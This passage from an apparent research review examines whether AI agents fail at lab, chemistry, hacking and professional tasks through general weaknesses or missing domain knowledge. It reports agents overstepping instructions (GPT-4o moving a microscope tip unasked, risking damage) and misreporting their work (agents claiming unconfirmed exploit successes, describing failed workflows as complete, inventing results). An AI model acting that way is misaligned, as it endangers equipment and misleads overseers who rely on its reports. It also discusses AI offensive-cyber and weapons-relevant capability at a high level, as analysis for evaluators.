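Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, connected language models to an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a fine tip across it. In their system, AILA, a planner reads the user's request and passes it to one of two agents. One agent searches the microscope's documentation and writes Python code to run the instrument. The other improves and analyses the images. If an agent cannot finish its work, it can ask for help, and the system passes the task to the other agent.

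The researchers also created AFMBench, a set of 100 tasks for the real microscope. Some tasks required a single basic operation, while others required the model to take an image, analyse it and calculate a result. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Claude had consistently done best in earlier question-and-answer tests about materials, but on AFMBench its error rate was 51.7%, compared with 29% for GPT-4o.

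Claude did almost as well as GPT-4o on tasks that involved only the documentation, scoring 85.3% to GPT-4o's 88.3%. Claude's most common error, in 28.3% of attempts, was giving a task to the wrong agent, while GPT-4o's was writing faulty code. Mandal and colleagues retested Claude with different software connecting it to the tools and got similar results, so the original software probably doesn't explain them.

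These errors are evidence for masked competence, because choosing between two agents takes little knowledge of materials. AILA's design required this choice, but removing it did not help much. When the researchers gave a single agent all the tools on ten of the tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 70% to 58%, and the other models' results hardly changed.

The study shows that a model's rank on questions about materials can be a poor guide to its rank at operating a microscope. It cannot establish how much of Claude's knowledge went unused, because the earlier questions came from other benchmarks and did not match the microscope tasks.

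GPT-4o also took actions that nobody had requested. In one case, when told only to change the cantilever, the small arm that holds the tip, it also moved the tip in a way that could have caused damage. Small changes in the wording of a request affected how much of the task it completed. It still completed five harder experiments, including estimating the number of layers in a flake of graphene, a form of carbon. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates cannot be used to estimate those of models from late 2026.

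Newer models have since run a related instrument successfully. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, had models prepare the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope. People can spend hours on this by trial and error, because they cannot see the atoms at the end of the tip and a voltage pulse may sharpen or blunt it. After an expert had trained the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed the task without further help, in 71 and 116 minutes respectively. An expert confirmed both results. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini failed with the same instructions.

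The agents had more trouble with unexpected faults. The researchers bent one tip on purpose, and the agent never worked out what was wrong, although a person could not get that tip to work properly either. In another run, the agent stopped because it could not find a clean area of the sample. After a researcher turned the sample by hand, the agent finished in 29 minutes.

Two successful runs are too few to estimate a success rate. During training, the expert taught the agent how to tell dirt on the surface from a fault in the tip, so the success could reflect better agent skills, added knowledge, or both. The experiment was in physics, so it is only indirect evidence about chemistry.

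### Chemistry workflows

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Crucible* that the strongest models outperform expert chemists on average on ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 questions. Their own benchmark tests whether agents can do chemical research with software. It has 75 specialised tools and 1,078 tasks, which range from designing molecules to interpreting measurements. For laboratory work, the agents use robot simulators or receive results from published experiments.

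The best of the 14 models, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 out of 1. The hardest tasks were planning how to make a molecule and improving a reaction's conditions over several experiments. A model that ranked twelfth overall did best at improving reaction conditions, so the overall score is a poor guide to that skill.

Agents often submitted chemically invalid results even though their software had run without errors. For example, a calculation can finish normally and return a plausible energy even if the agent entered the wrong spin state for the molecule's electrons. An agent needs to know some chemistry to notice such a mistake, so this kind of failure could reflect a lack of knowledge.

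Some of the low scores may come from the grading. An agent can propose up to ten ways to make a molecule, but it gets credit only if one of them matches the route in the original patent, even if another would work in practice. Liu, Li and colleagues also did not test Claude, Gemini or GPT-6, so their results do not show how well the best models would do.

*FrontierChallenge* (2026) tested some stronger models on 97 workflows from six scientific fields. Average scores, which reward partial progress, ranged from 67.5 to 87.9 out of 100, but agents fully completed only 3.1% to 20.6% of the workflows. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score and tied for the highest completion rate. Analytical chemistry was one of the fields where partial progress was least likely to lead to a complete result. In about three-quarters of the failed runs with one scaffold, Claude Code, the agent ended by describing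 the work as complete.

Physical chemistry laboratories provide even less evidence. *LabApprentice* (2026) cites a study in which agents sent 607 protocols to an automated laboratory, and experts judged only 24.9% of them executable. Agents that plan such work often ignore container limits, liquid volumes or safety rules. A person following a protocol might correct a volume that doesn't fit the tube, but an automated system may fail.

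Demonstrations of "autonomous" chemistry can also mislead, because people may still do much of the physical work. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) cautions that an agent's involvement does not mean that it prepared the samples or ran the whole experiment. Even a fully automated success needs repeating, since agents can give different results from one run to the next. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) identifies this variation as a limitation in work on atomic layer deposition, a method for building very thin films. But *ChemWorld* (2026) points out that limited samples, instruments and time make it hard to repeat a physical experiment many times under the same conditions. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, conclude that automated laboratories have shown what is possible in restricted settings, but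 not that they can work reliably without supervision.

Safety assessments can also have little evidence about chemistry. For biological weapons, Reflection AI tested its Beam model on four question sets and two ABC-Bench tasks, and ran a small trial with people. For chemical weapons, the only test results in its assessment come from 408 multiple-choice questions.

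## The case that general agent weaknesses hide real competence

A model that answers expert questions but fails at the related task may already know enough to do it. On the masked-competence view, it fails because of general weaknesses that would cause failure on any long task, in any subject. Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity, where several groups have read the records of failed attacks step by step.

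### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion. An English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim", while one who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin because they never learned it lacks the knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction to machines.

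Psychologists cannot tell from a failure alone which of these has happened, so they remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Babies drop their toys as if they did not expect them to fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Researchers showed babies puppet shows, which only required them to look. The babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they did know about gravity. Chimpanzees do not speak, but their vocal tracts might be the reason, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

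Claims that an AI model has masked competence can all be tested in the same way. Whoever makes one should name the obstacle and predict that the model will succeed once it is removed.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, which avoids assuming that models know things as people do. They call the obstacles auxiliary factors and describe three kinds:

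- A test can make demands that have nothing to do with the ability in question. Language models did well at analogies between strings of letters but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Defenders of the models replied that the shuffled version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without running code.
- The model may have too little computation. Some models fail when they must answer at once but succeed when they can write out their reasoning first.
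- Another process inside the network can interfere. A network may have learned a general method for arithmetic while answers it memorised earlier still get in the way.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily suspect that a good score hides a lack of competence, but seldom suspect that a bad score hides competence. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that neither passing nor failing a single test settles whether a model has a capacity.

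Whether an obstacle is auxiliary depends on what evaluators want to measure. Remembering a stolen password is separate from knowing how attackers break into databases, but it is part of being able to attack a network alone. Evaluators testing whether a model can carry out an attack today must therefore count a forgotten password as a failure. The claim that weaknesses mask competence is about the model's knowledge and what it might do once those weaknesses are fixed.

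### General weaknesses in failed attacks

A weakness is general if it would also spoil long tasks in unrelated fields. Common examples are losing track of what has happened, issuing malformed commands, not checking results and stopping too early.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 failed runs by five penetration-testing systems, which look for security weaknesses by attacking computers with the owner's permission. In 58% of the failures, the agent used its tools successfully but failed later in the run. Some agents forgot passwords they had found. Others committed to one line of attack too soon, or kept gathering information and never used it. Deng and colleagues note that similar limits appear in software engineering and web navigation, which supports calling them general.

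*Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) describes an agent, VulnBot, that marked stages complete once it had worked out how to attack, before retrieving the flag. It also repeated finished stages and began to treat flags it had already captured as suspect. Its failed tasks averaged about 33 of the 40 permitted rounds, and none failed for lack of budget.

Agents also reported many false successes in *From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave three systems the catalogue number of a publicly known vulnerability and asked them to exploit it, for example by retrieving a particular file. The systems reported success in 132 of 360 runs, but the researchers could confirm only 69.

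The agents in that study were told which vulnerability to attack, and they still failed 291 times. But the catalogue number they were given doesn't explain how to exploit the flaw. Many runs failed when the agent tried to trigger it, partly because of badly built exploits, so some agents may not have known how to carry out the attack. The underlying models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, are also well behind those of late 2026.

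Malformed commands are the hardest weakness to classify. A Python indentation error has nothing to do with security, but an agent that gives a specialised hacking tool the wrong option may not know a fact about the tool. Deng and colleagues grouped wrong syntax, missing tools, misread output and gaps in knowledge into one category, which made up the other 42% of failures. When they gave one system the tool documentation it lacked, its success rate on 104 web challenges rose from 27% to 38%. The system seems to have lacked knowledge, although the documentation explained how to use tools, not how attacks work.

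### Koyalwar's audit of hacking runs

In *Watching Agents Work*, Tarun Koyalwar, a researcher at the security company ProjectDiscovery, examined what agents did when they failed rather than how often they succeeded. Koyalwar presented the work in August 2026 at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference.

The audit used Argus, a set of 60 deliberately vulnerable web applications, 54 of which worked. Each agent received a short instruction to hack the target, but no source code or hints. The audit tested Anthropic models up to Claude Opus 4.8 and four models that anyone can download: Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and two versions of DeepSeek V4.

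Koyalwar then checked the failures against the logs by hand. In 46, the agent had attacked the right flaw but could not finish, and in one it had not found the flaw. One agent named the right vulnerability and technique three times over 40 turns but did something else each time. Another worked out the whole attack but forgot to encode one character in a web form. A third read the correct server name in a file, then sent 24 requests to the wrong server. Knowing more about web security would not have helped with the last two errors.

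It is unclear exactly what Koyalwar counted. The number 54 first refers to the usable targets, but it is also the total that includes the 1 and the 46. That total seems to count failures, because Koyalwar writes that more methodology would not have "rescued the other fifty-three". If so, seven failures are unexplained.

The total also looks too small. Kimi K3 missed 9 targets, and two models from another family solved only 32 and 26. If those figures refer to the same targets, these three models alone failed 59 times. Koyalwar calls the failures an "admissible set" but does not explain what made a failure admissible, and any selection could have favoured near misses. A trade-press report by Underhill (2026), in *BSides 2026*, gives 54 only as the number of targets. If the 1 and the 46 also count targets, the missing seven could be ones that every model solved, but then they would not have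 needed rescuing. Whether the counts are of failures or targets, failures to finish far outnumber failures to find the flaw, but a percentage based on them would be unreliable.

ProjectDiscovery sells a hacking agent called Neo and has advertised its results on the same benchmark. The company would benefit if customers believed that models know enough and mainly need help to act. Koyalwar also mentions no second reader, whereas two researchers independently classified the failures in Deng and colleagues' study. Pensar, which created Argus but also sells an agent, reports a similar pattern in *Introducing Apex* (2026), where an agent often found the weakness and then failed at the last step.

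Koyalwar acknowledges that when an agent failed to finish, the audit could not establish whether it lacked the ability to execute the attack or had the ability but the prompt, budget or particular run failed to bring it out. Koyalwar tried two ways of separating these cases, and their results differed about fivefold. More attempts or a larger budget could help an agent that has the ability, but one that lacks it probably needs a better model.

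Some failures on Argus look like poor elicitation. ProjectDiscovery reports that Neo solved 51 of the 60 challenges and that almost all of the other nine attempts ended when it reached its limit of $20 per challenge. When both agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, Neo solved 33 challenges and Pensar's agent had 21 confirmed solves, so the model's own knowledge can't explain the difference. Neo may have had a better scaffold or a larger budget, but ProjectDiscovery had also repaired parts of the benchmark and may have built security expertise into Neo.

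Agents may also have more trouble finding flaws outside such tests. An agent on Argus gets the address of an application that contains a flaw. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, which covers models from 2025, describes a real investigation in which an agent received three directories on a server. The agent attacked them for an hour, making about 500 tool calls, and found nothing. A human investigator searched for more directories, found an exposed administration page and logged in with a default password, all in about five minutes.

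Wiz Research and Irregular credit the models with encyclopedic knowledge of attacks, so the agent probably knew about default passwords. They blame the failure on a tendency to try variations of one method where a person would change approach. This could be a general weakness, but it could equally be missing domain knowledge, since experienced testers learn on the job when to abandon a lead.

### What happens when developers repair the weaknesses

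If general weaknesses are the obstacle, agents should succeed more often once developers fix those weaknesses. In one small example, from the laboratory run of ABC-Bench's robot task, the model corrected its commands after a single error message.

Deng and colleagues added a component that estimates the difficulty of a line of attack and the strength of the evidence for it. Planning failures fell from 58% to 27%, while failures from missing tools and knowledge did not change. This supports masked competence fairly directly, because such estimates do not teach an agent any new attacks. The complete system, PentestGPT v2, took over four of five machines on a simulated company network, where earlier systems took over at most two. But it also included 38 security tools and a library of expert attack patterns, so better planning explains only part of the improvement.

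*Staying on the Attack Path* reports that Intentest, an agent designed to keep better track of its progress, largely avoided VulnBot's errors. Its few remaining failures were on expert-level tasks that combined several vulnerabilities and required knowledge of how a web framework works internally. Poor tracking had apparently hidden knowledge that was sufficient for most of the tasks but not for the hardest.

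*Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) tested the common idea that agents fail on long attacks because they forget. Extra memory, another attempted repair, improved neither of two systems and nearly tripled the older one's reasoning time. In the newer system, every finding had stayed in the model's context, so there was nothing to recall. The agents seemed to have evidence for a way forward but not use it.

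The paper interprets this as a failure to commit to a plan, which would be another general weakness. But an agent may also ignore a clue because it does not understand it, which would be a lack of knowledge. Those who argue that general weaknesses hide real competence cannot name a new weakness each time a repair fails, because then no result could count against their view.

### How the gap closed in cybersecurity

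The masked-competence explanation also predicts that better general skills should be enough to close the gap. If models already have the knowledge, developers should not have to teach them more about the field.

Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview fits this prediction. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack, and attributes its hacking abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws it found in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. It was also the first model to finish UK AISI's 32-step range.

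The clearest gains came late in the attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes from public evidence that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, while Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting them. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on ExploitBench. Given a vulnerable version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch for the flaw, every model could trigger the flaw. Mythos Preview also ran its own code in 21 of 41 cases, which no other model did even once with the same scaffold. Like Koyalwar's agents, the other models reached the right flaw but could not finish the task.

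But exploiting a flaw takes different knowledge from triggering it. An attacker has to gain limited powers, such as reading or changing a piece of memory, and combine them to run code. This is specialist work, and the earlier models may not have known how to do it.

One version of ExploitBench also addressed a general weakness, stopping too early. Its scaffold sent models a warning when their budget was nearly gone and a prompt to continue if they stopped too soon. The other models still never ran their own code, so stopping early cannot have been the only obstacle.

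Anthropic's statement is also narrower than the version in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, which says that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. Carlini and colleagues say only that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities. General training in code may well have included repairing security flaws, and a model that learns to repair memory errors also learns how they work. Carlini and colleagues attribute the model's skill at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities to the same improvements.

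General training can therefore teach domain skill, especially in a field as close to programming as computer security. Anthropic's account is good evidence that a developer can close a gap without setting out to teach the subject, but much weaker evidence that Opus 4.6 already knew how to build the exploits.

Models' knowledge of security may also have increased in the same months. Mythos Preview is a new model rather than Opus 4.6 with better planning, and Carlini and colleagues compare the two models' actions but not their knowledge. Existing question sets might not have detected such an increase. CyberMetric, for example, barely separated strong hacking models from weak ones, so its questions were probably too easy to reveal a gain in expert knowledge.

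Biology is a better comparison because its question sets are harder. GPT-5.6 Sol was much better than GPT-5.5 at GeneBench-Pro's data analysis but barely better on two of SecureBio's question sets. The knowledge those questions test therefore cannot explain most of the improvement in data analysis, though other knowledge could.

One of Mythos Preview's exploits suggests that it was reasoning and not just recalling. Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, had once discussed the same plan of attack with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee says there was no public information about this technique. The model still needed detailed knowledge of the browser to make the plan work.

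Results across fields make it harder to blame the failures entirely on weak general skills. GPT-6 Astra took over a hardened network almost every time but failed in most of its attempts to write a cloning protocol, so the skills it used in a long attack were not enough for reliable work in biology. But it solved most of the cloning tasks at least once, and its failures on those tasks are more likely due to carelessness than missing facts.

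### Whether naming an attack shows knowledge

All of this assumes that models have the knowledge in the first place, which a sceptic can also doubt. Models have learned from a vast amount of writing about security, so they can easily name a likely attack when they see a familiar clue. Koyalwar found that most successful runs included a guess like "this is classic SSRF" (server-side request forgery, which means tricking a server into sending requests on the attacker's behalf). A student who had memorised a glossary could say the same without being able to attack anything. The agent that named the right technique three times without using it may not have known how.

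Millière and Rathkopf give supporters of masked competence part of an answer. They reject what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a method is not real competence if it differs from the one people use. They judge a method by whether it works in new cases. A network that has only memorised a table of sums cannot add new numbers, but one that has learned a general procedure can, even if no person adds that way.

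By this standard, pattern matching can be a real skill. Koyalwar reports that the guesses almost always worked and were faster and cheaper than a systematic search. In a test by Wiz Research and Irregular, an agent identified the software behind a simulated bank's website from the format of an error message and captured the flag in six steps. This is evidence of skill at finding flaws, but most of the failures in Koyalwar's audit came after the agent had found the flaw.

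The Argus targets may also have been less new to the models than Koyalwar suggests. Koyalwar argues that the models were not recalling answers, partly because every deployment generates a new flag. But Pensar released Argus publicly in March 2026, and ProjectDiscovery notes that it comes with exploit scripts for all 60 challenges. A model trained after the release could have learned the attacks without seeing the flags.

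A failed run is stronger evidence of knowledge if the agent got further before failing. Attacking the right flaw takes more than naming it, but the remaining steps may be the ones that require expertise. In one of Pensar's runs, the agent tricked a server into contacting a cloud provider's internal service and found out which account role the server used, but failed to extract the credentials. The agent may have made a slip, or it may not have known how to extract them.

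A complete and correct attack that fails because of one unencoded character is much better evidence of real competence. Koyalwar does not report how many of the 46 failures were like that. Someone with the logs could count them by correcting only the slip in each failed attack and rerunning it.

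## The case that question scores miss knowledge that action needs

A model can know every fact a question set tests and still lack knowledge the task requires. Question writers can only test what someone has put into words. People who do the work also learn which facts matter in a particular situation, what to check and what tends to go wrong. If models lack that judgement, more memory or a larger budget will do little to help them finish a task.

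### What a question gives away

PCR is the standard way to copy a stretch of DNA. A machine heats the DNA until its two strands separate, then cools it so that primers can attach. If the mixture stays too far above the primers' melting temperature, the primers won't attach.

Suppose a question describes a student whose PCR produced nothing. The student let the primers attach at 68°C, although they melt at 55°C. The same DNA, enzyme and machine worked with other primers. Which single change would most likely fix the reaction? The answer is to lower the attachment temperature, and a model needs only one rule to find it. The question writer has already told the model a great deal:

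- Something went wrong. In a laboratory, a bad reaction can go unnoticed until a later step fails.
- The fault lies in the PCR. A scientist who sees no product may also have to suspect the gel that should have made it visible.
- Temperature matters. The question gives two temperatures, while a laboratory notebook might hold dozens of details.
- The DNA, enzyme and machine are fine. The student knows this from a control reaction, which somebody had to think of running.
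- One change will fix the problem, so the model knows what an answer looks like and when to stop.

An agent that has to make the DNA gets none of this help. It must notice that the product is missing, suspect the PCR, run the control and then think of the temperature. Each of these steps requires some knowledge of biology, so a model could know the temperature rule and still fail before it gets to use it.

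Every design for one BenchBench-Cloning experiment lacked the same control, which may be an example of a gap in knowledge that question scores miss. Some of the systems would probably have answered correctly if a question had asked which control to add.

Multiple-choice questions give away even more, because the right answer is among the options. In Reflection AI's assessment of chemical weapons risk, the models compared scored between 58.6% and 78.2% on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. The company cautions that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an ability to act, since the questions don't require a model to combine its knowledge over several steps.

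People who use a chatbot have to frame the problem themselves. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives an example. Its writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, searched a public database for a half-remembered protein and got lost in the results. Claude could have explained each term, but the writer would still have had to work out what to do with the information. The article concludes that models can troubleshoot for people who know what to ask.

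Unlike a model answering questions, though, an agent can try something and see what happens. It can use an error message to correct a mistake, as o4-mini-high did with its robot commands. But a wrong spin state in a chemistry calculation may produce no error message, and an agent that doesn't know what to suspect will accept the result.

### Knowing how and knowing that

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person could learn to do something just by learning facts about it. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something differs from knowing that something is true. He rejected the view that people act intelligently by first considering the relevant facts and then applying them.

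The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out Ryle's main arguments, including that an infinite regress follows if people must consider a rule before they can act well. Suppose a chess player has to consider a rule before making a good move. The player could do this badly too, for example by picking a rule that doesn't fit the position. To consider the rule well, the player would first have to consider another rule, and so on without end, so the player would never move.

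Ryle also argued that facts are not enough. Hearing a list of truths would not immediately turn a poor player into a good one. He adapted a Lewis Carroll story about a student who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts this too, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. More statements won't help, because the student lacks the ability to draw the inference. The agent in Koyalwar's audit had a similar problem when it named the right technique three times without using it.

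Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how is a form of knowing that. On their account, you know how to swim if there is some way of swimming that you know is a way for you to swim. They reject the regress because people often use knowledge without considering it first. For example, someone leaving a room turns the doorknob without thinking about how doorknobs work.

One objection to their account is the case of a non-swimmer who watches a swimmer while an instructor says, "That is a way you could swim too." The non-swimmer now knows a fact about how to swim, but would still drown. Defenders of the account reply that knowing how to swim requires grasping that fact under a "practical mode of presentation", a form that can guide action. Critics find this idea obscure, or suspect that it assumes the know-how it is supposed to explain. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese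 has tried to clarify it by comparing these modes to computer programs, which break a task into operations that the machine can already perform.

Both sides agree that the non-swimmer can't swim. Whichever side is right, a person can answer a question about a task correctly without having the knowledge needed to do it, and a model with a high question score may also lack that knowledge. But the philosophical arguments cannot show how much practical knowledge a particular task takes or whether a particular model has it.

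The distinction is also less sharp for an agent that works in software. A model that writes the correct command for listing open network ports has done nearly everything that step requires. The agent's practical knowledge lies mostly in choosing steps, ordering them and noticing when one has failed.

Julia Tanney warns in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* that much of the recent debate misreads Ryle. According to Tanney, Ryle used "knowing how" to mean the ability to act intelligently without consulting instructions, and did not intend "knowing how" and "knowing that" to name two states of mind. On this reading, evaluators can find out whether a model knows how to clone DNA only by watching what it does.

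### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot easily put into words, such as how to keep a bicycle upright. Language models learn mainly from text, so they may lack knowledge that scientists never wrote down.

The sociologist Harry Collins found an example in the early 1970s while studying physicists who were trying to copy a new type of laser. Journals had published good instructions, but nobody succeeded without spending time in a laboratory that had a working laser, Collins recalls in *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (Physics Today, 2021). One reason was that a scientist working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laboratory saw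 a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and built one too.

Such gaps can last a long time. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Russian measurement of how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses. Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat it, and Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge.

Collins later distinguished several kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge, such as the length of the laser wire, is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because they don't realise it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balance. Collective tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a group. Commoncog, a website about expertise, notes that people can in principle write down all relational tacit knowledge, but that researchers who study experts often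 need weeks or months to do so.

This classification helps show what a language model could know. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which uses similar categories, argues that AI assistants will probably help little with muscle memory, such as the feel of a pipette, but could pass on undocumented adjustments to a protocol and combine knowledge from several fields.

### Evidence from weapons programmes

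Several governments that tried to build weapons from detailed written designs found the designs insufficient. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied the historical record and interviewed weapons designers. They argue that if a generation of designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and later engineers would have to reinvent much of the work.

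The physicists who began the American bomb project expected the design to be easy once they had the nuclear material. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, Robert Oppenheimer thought in 1942 that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The Los Alamos laboratory had around 3,000 technical staff less than three years after it was first planned. Some had come because the laboratory also took on purifying plutonium, but many worked on engineering problems the physicists had expected to be simple.

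The Soviet Union had a better starting point, because the spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of an American bomb. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their research, MacKenzie and Spinardi report that Soviet scientists still needed four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the American project.

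These delays also had other causes. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept, too, that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, describes a closer test of written instructions in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Soviet institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the factory still took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the protocol to the factory's equipment, staff and local conditions took three years of experiments, and the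 result differed from the original.

*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) finds similar obstacles in South Africa's programme and in the Japanese terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy made these obstacles worse, because people who must hide their work cannot easily share what they learn.

Tacit knowledge is only part of this explanation too. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book on the subject, reviewed by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, also blames rigid planning, political interference and poor coordination. Despite these problems, the Soviet Union eventually made anthrax in very large quantities. Lynn Eden asks whether the argument still holds for newer tools such as CRISPR, which made editing DNA much easier.

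*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, presents the strongest challenge, arguing that safety assessments should stop treating tacit knowledge as a reliable barrier. It proposes breaking technical work into "elements of success" that a model can describe in words. Its main historical case is a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. It also reports that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

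The Norwegian case shows that an untrained person can sometimes do difficult technical work without an apprenticeship. But as *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) notes, he repeatedly had to solve unexpected problems, so he may have learned through practice some of what the instructions left out. One success is also weak evidence of how many people would fail, and making an explosive takes different skills from growing a virus.

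The poliovirus result comes from dialogues with models, so it is evidence about the quality of their instructions. The factory in Kazakhstan also had good instructions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that beginners cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong, and that even correct advice does not give them laboratory skill or the expertise to adapt the advice to local conditions.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as tacit. The RAND paper defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that people cannot easily articulate, so a tip stops being tacit once a model can generate it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that such tips are only one form of tacit knowledge. People also have skills they are unaware of, and some knowledge exists only in a team, where no single member has all of it. Both sides could therefore be right about different parts of the work. Collins's physicists might have learned from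 a model to shorten the wire, but the factory in Kazakhstan needed an experienced team, which a model could not have provided.

All these cases concern people and physical production, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that work in software. Such agents don't need manual skill or have to adapt to a factory.

### How Agents' Last Exam sorts its failures

More direct evidence comes from studies of why agents fail. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark of 1,490 tasks from 55 fields of professional computer work, including finance, engineering and medicine. Experts supplied projects they had already completed, many of which took days or weeks. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks and none in the hardest group.

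The researchers analysed the failures of another agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. Codex first read the logs of each failed run and summarised what the agent had done right and wrong, citing evidence for each claim. GPT-4o then assigned each summary to a category. The results exclude runs that ended because time or computing resources ran out.

| Group | Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
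| Understanding | Missing domain knowledge | 25% |
| Understanding | Invented data or results | 6% |
| Approach | Wrong strategy | 30% |
| Approach | Stopped early or left out required work | 17% |
| Execution | Wrong output format or location | 10% |
| Execution | Programming or calculation error | 8% |
| Execution | Trouble with graphical software | 4% |

Errors in understanding and approach account for 78% of the failures. Sun and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of domain knowledge rather than poor execution.

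Their categories don't support that conclusion. The sorting instructions define an approach failure as one where the agent "understood the domain but chose the wrong plan". By that definition, only 25% of failures came from missing domain knowledge. Someone who believes in masked competence could cite the same table to argue that three quarters of failures had some other cause.

The wrong-strategy category makes the largest difference, raising the share to 55% if all of it counts as domain knowledge. But it combines two kinds of mistake that the published figures do not separate. An agent that chooses an unsuitable statistical method may not know the field well enough, while one that ignores an explicit instruction has a general weakness.

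Even the 25% is uncertain. GPT-4o classified failures by whether a domain expert would have avoided the mistake. An expert would avoid most mistakes, including careless ones, so this test could put too many failures in the category. Codex also did not read the full transcripts, which may have contained clues about why an agent went wrong.

One of the benchmark's medical tasks shows how hard it is to sort these failures. An agent had to examine nine chest X-rays and decide which of two readers had correctly marked a collapsed area of lung. It submitted all the required files in the correct format, but the logs contained a detailed review of only a few images. It decided the other cases from coordinates and rules of thumb, and scored 33%. Perhaps it could have read the remaining images and didn't try, which would be a general weakness. Or perhaps it fell back on the coordinates because it could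 not read the images, which would be a lack of medical skill.

Other results in the paper support the knowledge explanation somewhat better. Codex with GPT-5.5 scores 82% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench but completed only 23.3% of the exam's Linux tasks, so general command-line skill was not enough for specialised professional work. But the exam's tasks also take longer, which gives small errors more chances to add up.

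Sun and colleagues also compared changing the model with changing the scaffold. Twelve models using the same scaffold completed between 4.3% and 21.1% of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 scored between 19.1% and 24.0% across five scaffolds. The scaffold should have mattered more if general weaknesses were the main problem and a scaffold could repair them. But the twelve models varied greatly in overall strength, and a better model may also plan better and persist longer. The comparison suggests that scaffolds alone won't close the gap, but it doesn't show what the weaker models lack.

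### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

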